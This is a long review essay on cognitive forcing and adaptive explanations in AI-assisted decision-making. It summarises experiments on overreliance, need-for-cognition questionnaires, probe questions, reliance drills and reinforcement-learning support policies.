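Buçinca and colleagues suggested stricter forcing for the low group, partly because its members seemed willing to put up with it. They did not propose withholding anything from this group. Its ratings did not change significantly with forcing. In the high group, whose members enjoy thinking more, average trust fell from 3.89 out of 5 with the ordinary designs to 3.56 with forcing, and members also liked the forcing designs less.

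### Showing none, part or all of an explanation

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), by de Jong, Paananen, Tag and van Berkel, makes the missing comparison. In the first of two studies, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. In both studies, an AI suggested a solution, which was sometimes wrong, and gave no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

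A partial explanation is a form of cognitive forcing because users have to work out the missing part. This could keep them from accepting an answer after a quick glance, as a complete explanation lets them do. But partial explanations did not work best, which suggests that effort is not all that matters.

Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This result is easier to reconcile with the maze experiments, in which people caught more errors when checking was easier. Finding the missing part of an explanation takes effort that could have gone into checking the answer.

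The result also counts against withholding explanations as a general policy, because the people who saw none over-relied the most on average. However, both tasks had answers a careful person could check. De Jong and colleagues suggest that partial explanations could be useful in medical diagnosis, but a doctor often cannot check a diagnosis as easily as a spelling correction.

People with a high need for cognition benefited more from explanations and performed better as a result. Withholding explanations from people with a low need for cognition would help only if explanations made them worse off than having none, and a smaller benefit does not show that. Suppose explanations cut overreliance by 20 points in the high group and 5 in the low group. Taking explanations away from the low group would still raise its overreliance by 5 points.

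Participants' confidence mattered as well as their motivation. In a later workshop paper, *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) reports that participants engaged with the forcing when they felt able to reason through the task, and otherwise relied on the AI. The same person, with the same questionnaire score, could therefore think hard about an easy problem and give up on a difficult one.

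### Explanations without recommendations

Designers could also keep the explanation and withhold the recommendation. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) defines cognitive forcing as initially withholding the machine's decision while providing information that helps the user decide. The meal experiment doesn't fully fit this definition, because participants received the suggestion and explanation together.

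*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) reports three experiments on whether people process an AI's explanations deeply enough to learn from them. Participants saw two meals and chose the one with more of a particular nutrient (fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre). Each nutritional fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat, was relevant to three questions. The first tested whether participants already knew the fact, the second came with the AI's help, and the third tested whether they had learned it.

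| Design | Participants | Better decisions with the AI's help? | Learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation together | 251 | Yes | No |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 268 | Yes | No |
| Explanation only | 221, then 300 in a replication | Yes | Yes |

Gajos and Mamykina had expected people to learn from the second design, which is the same as the update design in the meal experiment. Their explanation is that people who have a recommendation can act on it without thinking much about the reasons, while people given only the fact about avocados have to apply it to the two meals themselves.

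This complicates the usual account of why forcing works. Buçinca and colleagues hoped that people who answered first would become curious about why the AI disagreed and study its explanation. If they had studied it, they should have learned something. Perhaps the update design reduces over-reliance mainly because people already have their own answer and can stick to it without reading anything. If so, a system might be able to ask for the user's answer first, then show only the AI's recommendation, and lose little. That would help the case for withholding explanations, but none of the designs Buçinca and colleagues reported tested it.

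With explanation-only support, people might reason carefully from a wrong explanation to a wrong answer. The experiments could not measure this kind of overreliance because the AI was always right, although participants were told only that it was usually right. An explanation can also give the recommendation away. If only one of the meals contains avocado, for example, a note about the fat in avocados makes the recommendation easy to guess.

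### Forcing questions for AI-assisted writing

Most experiments on cognitive forcing use short questions with one right answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested it on longer work. Their 214 participants had writing tasks such as analysing a long set of product reviews. An AI produced a draft and a plan of the steps it would take. Participants then judged whether the result was ready to use.

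Before reviewing the draft, one group of participants answered questions that required them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions. For example, a plan to summarise the most common complaints assumes that common complaints matter more than serious ones. A second group answered questions, called WhatIf, about how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth answered none.

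The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not make the task feel more mentally demanding. So the trade-off in the meal experiment, where people did best with the systems they found hardest, isn't inevitable. Asking both kinds of question worked no better than asking about assumptions alone, and Ghosh and colleagues suggest that combining them may even be harmful. This is a reason to be cautious about stricter forcing for people with a low need for cognition, because more questions may not produce more useful thought.

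Participants, however, thought the WhatIf questions were more helpful, so a company that chose between the two versions by asking its users would have picked the less effective one.

Participants' attitudes to thinking and their familiarity with generative AI affected how likely they were to revise their first judgment of the AI's work, but overreliance depended mainly on which questions they had answered. This suggests that, for designers, the choice of question matters more than the choice of user, at least in this kind of writing task. The experiment did not vary whether people could see the AI's plan, so it did not test the effect of withholding it.

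### Whether need for cognition matters elsewhere

Other experiments have not consistently found that need for cognition makes a difference. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications. Some participants had no AI help, some saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence and accuracy, and the rest also saw one of four kinds of explanation. The AI was wrong on three of the eight applications.

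People with high and low need for cognition were about equally accurate (*p* = 0.78) and found the decisions about equally difficult. Using the full range of scores instead of a median split made no difference. Both groups ranked the explanation as more important to their decisions than the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy, although the researchers had expected the low group to rank it last.

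Equal accuracy doesn't prove equal overreliance, as Doctor A and Doctor B show. But Cau and Spano also report that in their earlier study of job applications, where explanations were available on demand, the two groups did not differ in accuracy or overreliance.

They suggest that differences might appear only when a design demands effort, such as asking users to answer first or to open the explanation themselves. Two studies of music recommendations are consistent with this. In the first, users had to open the explanations, which made people with a low need for cognition more confident about their playlists and people with a high one less confident. In the second, the explanations were always visible and the difference disappeared. However, the job applications study had on-demand explanations and found no difference. Gajos and Mamykina's explanation-only design, which Cau and Spano do not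 count as forcing, also led to more learning among people with a high need for cognition.

Forcing can also fail altogether. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 participants predicted violence by psychiatric patients. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias caused by the AI's recommendations, especially among people with a low need for cognition. As with bail decisions, nobody can verify such a prediction when it is made, so forcing people to think may not give them a better basis for judging it. The result supports the worry that forcing helps least the people who dislike mental effort, but it doesn't show that hiding explanations would help them more.

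### Forcing in everyday work

Most of this evidence comes from single sessions with people who had little else to do. But with the 30-second wait, a doctor who makes 100 decisions a day would spend 50 minutes a day waiting. De Jong points out that employers who measure speed will find that delay hard to justify, especially if a competing product gives the same advice immediately. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist quoted by Communications of the ACM, expects professionals in fields such as healthcare and law to tolerate friction better than consumers do, since consumers tend to abandon systems that require effort.

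The effect of forcing may also wear off. People who see the same warning repeatedly learn to dismiss it, and de Jong suspects that they could learn to answer a prompt for reflection just as automatically. A doctor who must enter her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's might start typing whatever comes to mind.

One response is to use forcing less often. Buçinca and colleagues propose reserving the most effective forms for the small share of decisions where they are likely to improve the outcome, taking into account the AI's uncertainty and the user's need for cognition. De Jong similarly argues that a novice may benefit from having to reason before seeing the AI's answer, while an expert who can already judge the advice may just find it tedious. But a system that treats the two differently has to assess their competence, and de Jong asks whether the system, the employer or the professionals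 themselves should make that decision.

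## Can a system tell which users will over-rely?

Premise 2 is that designers can identify the users whom explanations would mislead. How they might do so depends on why people over-rely. The cause may be a stable trait, like need for cognition, that changes little over the years and affects all kinds of work. If so, a questionnaire on someone's first day in a job could be enough. The cause may also be a passing state, such as tiredness, hurry or the confidence that follows a run of good advice, which a system would have to keep checking for. Or it may be a habit that someone has formed with one AI on one task. A system could detect this from how the person does the task, but that would reveal little about how they would behave with different software.

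### How stable overreliance is

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* reports two experiments in which participants played doctors treating aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules for matching symptoms to medicines, so every case was a logic puzzle and medical knowledge didn't help. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but weaker one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It also gave a short explanation, naming an intermediate symptom that pointed to the medicine. The researchers counted an answer as overreliance when it matched the AI's recommendation and that recommendation was not the best medicine.

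In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without a countdown timer. In the second, 316 people worked a single 20-minute shift, some with a timer and some without. The researchers classed participants in the upper half of overreliance rates as over-reliers. In both experiments, whether a person was an over-relier early on predicted whether they were one later.

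The link was highly statistically significant but not especially strong. Assuming half the participants counted as over-reliers each time, the published test statistics imply that about 70% stayed in the same half, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Time pressure also mattered. In the second experiment, people who always saw the AI's advice before deciding accepted 41% of its flawed recommendations without a timer and 59% with one. In the first experiment, people's behaviour in an opening shift with a timer predicted which half they would be in for the remaining three shifts. Behaviour in an opening shift without a timer did not predict this, although that comparison involved only about 40 people. Participants who had worked with a timer also tended to keep working quickly after it was removed, so a temporary response to time pressure may have become a habit.

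Neither experiment tested anyone on a second task or on a second day. Consistent behaviour over twenty minutes could come from a lifelong trait or from a strategy that someone settled on in the first five minutes.

### What questionnaires predict

The participants also filled in personality questionnaires, including four questions on need for cognition. None of the traits significantly predicted overreliance. Among people without timers, those with a higher need for cognition seemed to over-rely less (reported correlation −0.31, *p* = 0.10). The researchers suggest that the puzzles may have been enjoyable enough to engage even people who dislike mental effort, and that so few questions give only a rough measure of a trait.

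*Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) reports a further experiment that used the same puzzles with 147 people. This time over-reliers scored significantly lower on need for cognition (*p* = 0.038), but the difference was not significant in the paper's second experiment, which had 526 participants (*p* = 0.13).

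Other recent work also finds that need for cognition matters somewhat. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, people with a lower need for cognition, lower fluid intelligence or more trust in AI were more likely to go along with an AI assistant whether it was right or wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. Need for cognition was the main trait linked to resisting persuasion, but in data pooled from three experiments, people one standard deviation above average on it were only 3.9 percentage points less likely to be persuaded.

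Feedback made a much bigger difference. A chatbot that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time when they never learned the right answers, and 21% of the time when they learned the answer after each conversation. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants paid for accuracy consulted a mostly wrong AI less often and gave more correct answers. A questionnaire completed beforehand would miss the effects of both feedback and payment.

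A trait also doesn't always predict over-reliance in the same direction. In Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, people with a high need for cognition accepted more of the AI's wrong choices. Results are also mixed for actively open-minded thinking, a measure of willingness to consider different opinions. Over-reliers scored lower on it in Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment. But in Ghosh and colleagues' writing experiment, reported in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people with higher scores judged the AI's work less accurately. Both results could be right, since an open-minded person might reject bad advice and also doubt good advice. Still, a designer who applied a cut-off score from one task to the other could withhold explanations from the wrong people.

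### The cost of using a questionnaire

Suppose that a hospital withholds explanations from the half of its doctors with the lowest need for cognition, hoping to catch the half who over-rely most. As an illustration, take the correlation of 0.31 at face value, ignoring its sign, and assume that both the trait and overreliance follow a normal distribution. For two such quantities with correlation *r*, the chance that a person falls in the high-risk half on both is 1/4 + arcsin(*r*)/2π. The chance of falling in the low-risk half on both is the same, so the two splits agree with probability

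1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

With *r* = 0.31, this is about 60%. The questionnaire would misclassify four doctors in ten, when tossing a coin would misclassify five.

| Strength of correlation | Users classified correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.14 | 54% |
| 0.31 | 60% |
| 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.81 | 80% |
| 0.95 | 90% |

The true figure for these puzzles may be closer to 54%. With 138 people, a correlation of 0.31 would have a *p*-value far below 0.10, so the two published numbers don't fit together. The *p*-value would match a correlation of about 0.14. (The paper may have printed a regression coefficient in place of the correlation.)

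Even at 60% accuracy, the questionnaire would misclassify 40 of every 100 doctors. The hospital would withhold explanations from 50 doctors, of whom 30 would be over-reliers and 20 would not, and another 20 over-reliers would still see explanations. If withholding helps each over-relier and harms each of the others, the policy does more good than harm only if the average benefit is more than two-thirds of the average harm. Choosing doctors at random would require the benefit to exceed the harm, so the questionnaire improves the odds, but not by much.

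### Probe questions

A system could instead test users with probe questions, which are cases with known answers where the system deliberately gives wrong advice to see whether the user accepts it. Swaroop and colleagues made every fourth alien puzzle a probe during the first half of the session. After two probes, which participants reached in about six minutes, a statistical model could tell over-reliers from the rest with 92% accuracy. Adding people's response times, personality scores and general willingness to follow the AI did not improve the accuracy.

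Easy puzzles worked better as probes than hard ones. Careful people may also accept a wrong answer to a hard puzzle, so accepting one is weaker evidence that a user will over-rely. Showing participants the wrong advice before rather than after they gave their own answer made no significant difference.

The 92% needs careful reading because an over-relier was again anyone in the upper half of the sample. Half the participants had to be over-reliers, however well the group did. If every doctor in a hospital caught at least 95% of the AI's mistakes, this definition would still label half of them over-reliers.

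The probes also helped define the groups they predicted, because Swaroop and colleagues classified participants by their overreliance in the first half of the session, probes included. Judging from the published timings, a typical participant had about seven chances to over-rely in those ten minutes, and about three of them were probes. Some of the agreement between the probes and the groups therefore comes from this overlap. The figure also seems to come from the best kind of probe, which only about a quarter of participants saw.

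A system that adapts to its users has to predict how they will behave later. In the earlier experiments, about 70% of people stayed in the same half of the sample from the first part of a session to the second. If that holds here and the two kinds of error are unrelated, a test that identifies people's half in the first part with 92% accuracy would identify their half in the second part with roughly 67% accuracy, which is still better than the questionnaire.

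Two probes can't do much better, as doctors A and B show. A accepts 80% of wrong recommendations and B accepts 20%. Suppose that probes are as hard to spot as ordinary mistakes and that each result is independent of the last. Flagging anyone who fails at least one of two probes would catch 96% of doctors like A, but also 36% of doctors like B. Requiring two failures would flag only 4% of doctors like B, but would miss 36% of doctors like A. Most doctors will differ less than A and B do, so they will be harder to tell apart.

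Swaroop and colleagues also asked participants about their motivation after the session. Over-reliers said they had put in less effort, felt less pressure and had less choice about doing the task. They did not report enjoying it significantly less or feeling less competent. Low commitment to this particular task could explain these answers at least as well as a fixed trait could. The researchers expect overreliance to vary with the task and the day, and they recommend measuring it again for each new task.

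### How selective help changes the user

A system that adapts to its users may also change how they behave. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, asked people to estimate how likely defendants were to violate the terms of their pretrial release. Participants first gave their own estimate and then, in some cases, saw a risk score from an algorithm. In one group of 200 people, the system chose at random when to show the score, so some people saw it more often than others. People who saw it less often tended to adopt it more often (correlation −0.23). Noti and Chen named this the scarcity effect. They suspect that people get used to constant advice and value rare advice more, but they did not test that explanation.

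In the alien experiments without timers, participants who saw the AI's advice in only some cases also over-relied on it more than participants who always saw it. The difference disappeared under time pressure, perhaps because people were already relying on the AI heavily.

The effect may also depend on who receives the advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions. Some received AI advice on all eight, while others received none on two of the first six. On the last two decisions, people who rated their own financial skills highly accepted the advice 53.3% of the time if the AI had earlier withheld advice and 38.2% if it had not. Everyone else accepted it slightly less often if the AI had withheld advice (68.1% compared with 73.4%), but that difference could be due to chance. Participants who had advice withheld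 had also been told that the AI would give advice when it was likely to help, which may have made the advice seem more valuable. All the advice was sound, so accepting it more often was not overreliance.

All of these experiments withheld whole recommendations, so applying their results to explanations is an extrapolation. A user who still sees every recommendation may get just as used to them. But if the effect carries over, explaining only occasionally could make each explanation more persuasive. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants treated a missing explanation as a reason to reject the answer. A system that measured overreliance while explanations were always on could then misjudge how users would behave once explanations became rare.

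### Probes in real work

Wrong advice harms nobody in an experiment about aliens, but Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose using it in workplaces in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. In a reliance drill, an organisation deliberately makes the AI's advice worse and checks whether users notice, much as companies send their own staff fake scam emails to see who clicks. For example, a language model told to mislead its user might attribute a patient's unusual heart sound to a narrowed valve when the real cause is a hole in the heart. They describe a procedure and suggest a trial to test it, but report no results.

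Hunter and colleagues' main example is software that drafts doctors' emails to patients. About one draft in a thousand would contain a small but important medical error. If the doctor tried to send it, the system would block it and point out the mistake. Doctors could suspend these drills when an email was urgent. Where a mistake could be catastrophic, as in nuclear command, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment, accepting that people may behave differently there.

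A system can easily block an email, but a doctor who reads a false diagnosis during a consultation may repeat it to the patient before the system can correct it. Using an invented patient avoids that risk, but Swaroop and colleagues point out that doctors will know when a patient is fake. A hospital could avoid deception by waiting for the AI to make real mistakes and recording who accepted them. But for many diagnoses, it might learn late or never that the AI was wrong.

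Staff can also pass every probe by rejecting every recommendation, so a hospital that used only wrong advice would reward its Doctor Bs and might create more of them. The hospital would need to include advice known to be right and count how often staff reject it. Hunter and colleagues recognise that drills could make staff too sceptical or anxious about being tricked, or lead them to switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. They propose explaining the drill's purpose to users afterwards, and starting with a simple warning, followed by training courses for people who keep failing.

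This kind of debriefing is fair to staff, but it makes the measurement outdated. A doctor who has just learned that she missed a planted error will probably read the next few drafts more carefully, so her score describes how she worked before the drill. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that such feedback can change behaviour a lot. Scores may also drift as she gains experience or the AI improves. At one probe per thousand emails, a doctor who handles 100 emails a day would see two probes in 20 working days, and by then the first result might no longer apply.

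None of these safeguards determines who may see the results. A list of doctors who accept wrong advice would interest a manager planning redundancies or an injured patient's lawyer as much as it would interest the software's designer. The hospital could keep each score inside the software and delete it at the end of the shift, and would lose little if overreliance depends mostly on the task and the day.

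### Finding the people whom explanations mislead

On the evidence so far, a system can roughly sort people by how often they accept wrong advice on one task in one session. Premise 2 requires something more specific, because withholding explanations helps only people who over-rely more when they see them. Someone who accepts every recommendation will still do so without explanations. In the alien experiments, every piece of advice included an explanation, so over-reliers may have been following the explanations or hardly looking at them.

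To tell these people apart, a system would have to probe the same person with and without explanations. Suppose a doctor accepts 70% of wrong recommendations when they come alone and 80% when they come with an explanation. That 10-point rise is about twice the average in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The system would need about 150 probes of each kind for the difference to be even twice its standard error. This would take more than 13 years at one probe per thousand emails and 100 emails a day.

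Pooling results from many people would be much faster. A designer could compare doctors who see explanations with doctors who don't, and check whether explanations mislead less skilled doctors on average, for example. But the designer would then be classifying doctors by skill, and some less skilled doctors might be using explanations well.

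## Experiments that adapt AI support to the user

Even if a system could identify the users who over-rely, it would still need a better form of support to offer them. Several research teams have built systems that adapt their support to the person, the case or both, and most of these systems improved at least some people's decisions. But only one changed the explanation while leaving the recommendation on screen. Some hid the recommendation and the explanation together, and one also changed when the advice appeared. A system can do very well by showing no advice whenever the AI is wrong, but that result is little evidence about the effect of hiding explanations alone.

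### Learning which help to give

*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) used a computer to work out the best support from records of earlier decisions. Participants chose between two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as Daniel, an obese 31-year-old cook who wants to lose weight and become more flexible. Pilates, tai chi and yoga suit him better than running, dancing and rope skipping because they help with flexibility.

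On each question, the system could give one of four kinds of help:

- no help
- a recommendation with an explanation, such as "pilates supports flexibility goals"
- the explanation alone
- a button that revealed both

The list has no option for a recommendation without an explanation, which is what a user would see if a designer withheld explanations.

When the AI was wrong, its explanation was true but irrelevant. For example, it might recommend the second set to someone like Daniel because running lets him exercise as intensely as he can.

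The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program uses rewards to learn which action works best in each situation. They described each situation, or state, by five facts.

| Fact | Possible values |
|---|---|
| The person's need for cognition | Low or high |
| What the question turned on | Intensity, goal, safety or medical condition |
| The AI's uncertainty | AI right or AI wrong |
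| The person's record on that topic so far | Below 60% correct, or not |
| The person's score on three unaided questions at the start | Below half, or not |

This gives 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 possible states. The reward was

*r* = (1 − λ)*p* + λ*d*

where *p* is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly and 0 otherwise, and *d* is the same for a later question on the same topic, answered without help. Setting λ to 0 rewards only accuracy, and setting it to 1 rewards only learning.

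To collect data, the researchers gave 142 people 24 questions each with randomly chosen help, plus nine test questions with none. An algorithm called Q-learning then kept a score for each kind of help in each state, and updated it after every recorded decision:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *s* is the state, *a* is the help given, and *s*′ is the person's next state. α sets how far one decision moves the score, and γ sets how much later rewards count. When the goal was accuracy, the researchers set γ to zero, so the formula moves each score towards the share of correct answers that people gave with that help in that state. If people in some state had answered correctly 30% of the time with a recommendation and 60% of the time with no help, the system would give no help. The finished policy lists the highest-scoring help for each of the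 64 states.

The data contained 3,408 recorded decisions for 256 combinations of state and help, or about 13 per combination, and only about seven per combination when the AI was wrong. Any single entry in the policy could easily be due to chance, so the broad patterns deserve more attention than the details.

### What the policies did

When the AI was right, the policy for accuracy mostly showed the recommendation with its explanation, and sometimes the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong, the policy usually gave no help to people with a high need for cognition, while those with a low need got either no help or the button.

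The button was almost the same as no help for people with a low need for cognition, who clicked it only 21% of the time, compared with 52% in the high group. Putting explanations behind a button is a gentler alternative to withholding them, but many people with a low need for cognition will probably never see one.

The policy for learning gave the low group, people who dislike mental effort, the explanation without the answer, or the button, more often than it did the high group. Selective transparency would instead show the low group the answer and withhold the explanation.

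Buçinca and colleagues then tested the policies on new participants, 316 in one experiment and 964 in another. In both, some people got a recommendation and an explanation every time, as in most existing systems. The larger experiment added three groups, which got explanations alone, random help, or help chosen by a policy that rewarded accuracy and learning equally.

| Comparison | 316 people | 964 people |
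|---|---|---|
| Accuracy policy against constant recommendations and explanations, on accuracy | Better for both groups | Better for both groups |
| Learning policy against constant recommendations and explanations, on learning | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Learning policy against accuracy policy, on learning | Better for the low group only | No clear difference |

Some groups also did better than the AI. In the first experiment, the high group got 75% right with the accuracy policy, compared with 59% for people alone and 71% for the AI. In the second, the low group got 77% and the AI got 73%.

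Learning was harder to improve. The second experiment had fewer practice questions, which may have given people less to learn from. A later version of the paper, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2024), also attributes the difficulty to a shortage of techniques, because the researchers knew of only one kind of support that earlier work had shown to help people learn, an explanation without a recommendation.

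### A system that knows when it is wrong

The gains in accuracy are real, but they depend on information that no working system has. When Harvard's engineering school announced the work's journal publication in 2026, it said the system takes account of how confident the AI is. In the experiments, this "confidence" was whether the AI was actually right. The researchers acknowledge that this is unrealistic and say they did it to keep the results easy to interpret.

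With that information, it is not very hard to beat the AI. In the larger experiment, the AI was wrong on 4 of 15 questions. If a system showed its recommendation on the other 11 and stayed silent on those four, a person who accepted every recommendation and tossed a coin on the rest would get 13 right on average, or 87%, without thinking about exercise. Such a system is close to the perfect "strategic silence" that Khanna and colleagues treat as a theoretical benchmark. The benefit would be smaller with a real confidence score.

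Need for cognition probably contributed little to the gain in accuracy. The accuracy policies for the two groups did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.10), and both worked mainly by hiding wrong advice. The experiments could not measure what personalisation added, because neither included a group of participants for whom the system withheld advice on the same questions regardless of their questionnaire score.

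The group that saw only explanations is more relevant to premise 1. In the larger experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from explanations with recommendations, but they also over-relied more (*p* = 0.04 for both). People with a high need for cognition showed no such pattern.

These participants apparently engaged with what the AI told them, since they learned something, but they were misled anyway. Overreliance is usually explained as a lack of such engagement. A person who thinks carefully about the true statement that running is intense may still choose running because of it. Across all the policies in the first experiment, learning had almost no correlation with overreliance (*r* = 0.008).

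So explanations can mislead people with a low need for cognition even when they pay attention. But the experiment compared an explanation alone with an explanation plus a recommendation, and overreliance was lower when people saw both. It doesn't show how these people would respond to a recommendation alone.

### Silence for people who over-rely

Swaroop and colleagues adapted support to behaviour instead of personality. In their second experiment, 526 people treated imaginary aliens, and the researchers used two probe questions to classify each person as an over-relier or not after about six minutes. The system then followed a policy derived from earlier data.

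For over-reliers, the system showed its recommendation and explanation immediately when it was certain, and showed nothing when it was uncertain. Everyone else nearly always saw the advice immediately. They had to give their own answer first only when the puzzle was easy and the AI was certain.

The researchers compared this personalised policy with three others. One gave each person the policy meant for the other group, one always showed the advice immediately, and one chose the support at random. They scored the best medicine as 1, an acceptable one as 0.5 and a wrong one as 0, then subtracted the AI's average score. The table gives the results in hundredths of a point.

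| Policy | Over-reliers: score against AI | Over-reliers: seconds per puzzle | Others: score against AI | Others: seconds per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meant for their group | +3 | 33 | +5 | 51 |
| Meant for the other group | −3 | 38 | +8 | 40 |
| Advice always shown at once | −3 | 31 | +9 | 44 |
| Random | −10 | 39 | +9 | 49 |

Over-reliers did significantly better with their own policy than with any of the others. The other participants did not benefit from theirs, and their scores did not differ significantly between policies. Over the whole sample, the personalised policy did not significantly beat any alternative.

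The second row raises doubts about personalisation. The others in that row received the over-reliers' policy, which gave no AI support whenever the AI was uncertain. They scored at least as well as with their own policy, worked 11 seconds faster per puzzle and rated the AI as more helpful. The hospital in this game could apparently have given everyone the over-reliers' policy and skipped the probe questions without losing anything.

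The over-reliers' policy worked well partly because Swaroop and colleagues also assumed near-perfect knowledge of the AI's mistakes. They treated the AI as uncertain exactly when its recommendation was wrong, and as certain when it was right or second best. With a less reliable signal, it would be harder to choose between withholding advice by user and withholding it by case. Withholding good advice would hurt everyone somewhat, while withholding bad advice would help careful users less, because they catch more of it themselves. Separating careful users from over-reliers might then be worthwhile, but this experiment didn't test that.

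The support people saw early on also seems to have changed how they worked. Among people who were not over-reliers, those with the personalised policy accepted 41% of the wrong recommendations they saw in the second half of the session, compared with 18% for those with the random policy. In the team's previous experiment, everyone had random support for the first ten minutes, and people who were not over-reliers later accepted about 22% of wrong recommendations whichever policy followed.

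The researchers suspect that ten minutes of mixed support taught careful people to verify the AI's advice, while those who switched to another policy after six minutes settled into various habits, including accepting the advice and ignoring it. This analysis was exploratory. If they are right, designers can't assume that users will behave the same way when the kind of support changes, and a period of varied support might be useful training.

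These results do not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the recommendation, because the system always showed or withheld the two together.

### Different explanations at high and low trust

Srinivasan and Thomason did separate them. They tested doctors, with 20 in each group, and laypeople answering school science questions, with 30 in each group. For each of 30 cases, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's advice, learned the right answer, and then rated their trust out of ten. The advice always included a recommendation and a confidence score.

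The first test used explanations that supported the AI's answer. One group never saw them, another always did, and a third saw them only when their last trust rating was below 5. GPT-4o wrote a convincing explanation for every possible answer, including the wrong ones, so users couldn't tell from the quality of the writing whether the AI was right.

When trust was low, these explanations made people less likely to reject good advice. In cases where the person and the AI first disagreed, the adaptive group rejected 13–31% fewer correct recommendations and had 10–19% higher final accuracy than people who never saw explanations, depending on the task. The improvement was largest for laypeople with an overconfident AI, who had low trust most often.

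Showing explanations all the time did not work as well, and it made the doctors less accurate than showing none. The groups differed when trust was 5 or higher, where the adaptive group saw only the recommendation and the confidence score, while the constant group also saw an explanation. This is the best evidence so far that hiding an explanation but keeping the recommendation can help.

The paper tests whether adaptive explanations beat no explanations at low trust, but it reports no such test comparing adaptive with constant explanations, and each group had only 20 doctors. People who saw an explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before answering, so the comparison mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of the pause. Constant explanations may have worked badly because people saw so many misleading ones that they stopped believing the good ones. If so, the problem was how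 often the system explained its advice, regardless of the user.

The second test concerned moments of high trust, when overreliance was worst. If a person's last rating was above 8, the system added a counter-explanation, giving reasons the AI's answer might be wrong. In one case, the AI diagnosed a seven-year-old boy with acute laryngitis, an inflammation of the voice box. The counter-explanation kept this diagnosis but added that the pain was around his right tonsil, which might suggest tonsillitis or a sore throat from another infection.

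Among laypeople and doctors, showing counter-explanations when users' trust was high reduced overreliance by 10–23% and raised accuracy by 8–20%, compared with showing a recommendation and no explanation. Withholding the explanation was therefore the worse of the two designs when users were most at risk of accepting a mistake. Like supporting explanations, counter-explanations worked less well when people saw them every time.

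A third test, with laypeople, used only pauses. When trust was high, making people wait ten seconds before their final answer also reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, the system instead displayed a false message that the AI was thinking, which did not help. A short delay can therefore provide some of the benefit without changing the explanation.

The approach also worked when a real language model, Llama 3.1, answered the science questions. When trust was high, people who saw the model's counter-explanations accepted 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 56% for people who saw none. When trust was low, people rejected 44% of its right answers if they saw supporting explanations, compared with 65% without them.

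Part of these gains may come from differences between the moments the researchers compared. They assigned people to groups at random, but the explanations could then affect trust, so the low-trust moments in one group might involve different people or harder cases than those in another. A cleaner design would wait until someone's trust was low and then decide at random whether to show an explanation.

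The system also depended on users reporting their trust after every case. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the record of the interaction instead, such as how often the AI had recently been right. The best estimate had a correlation of 0.51 with users' own ratings. None of the five detected very high or very low trust well, and none scored above 0.5 on the standard measure they used. A detector scores 0.5 if it catches half the low-trust moments and half its alarms are false.

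A hospital could ask its doctors for a rating, and the researchers found that asking had little effect on behaviour. But participants based their ratings on the right answers, which they were given after every case. Doctors seldom learn the right answer so quickly, if at all.

### Learning a policy for one person

The systems so far sort people into groups or react to a single rating. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, by Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, describes Modiste, a system that starts with no information about a person and learns which support suits them as they work. For instance, one radiologist might read a certain kind of X-ray better with an AI's prediction, while another might do better with the opinions of senior colleagues.

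Modiste uses a contextual bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning that treats each decision separately. For each new case, it estimates how likely this person is to make a mistake with each kind of support, based on how they did on similar cases. It usually picks the support with the lowest estimated chance of a mistake, but sometimes tries one it has less data on. It updates its estimates after each answer.

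Bhatt and colleagues tested Modiste in simulations and with 80 people, who either identified animals in 100 images or answered 60 exam questions on subjects such as biology and US foreign policy. The options for the images were no support, an AI's prediction or a consensus of other people's labels; for the exam questions, they were no support or a language model's answer. The researchers conclude that personal policies are useful when people benefit from different support on different cases. In simulations where one kind of support was best throughout, Modiste did about as well as always giving that support.

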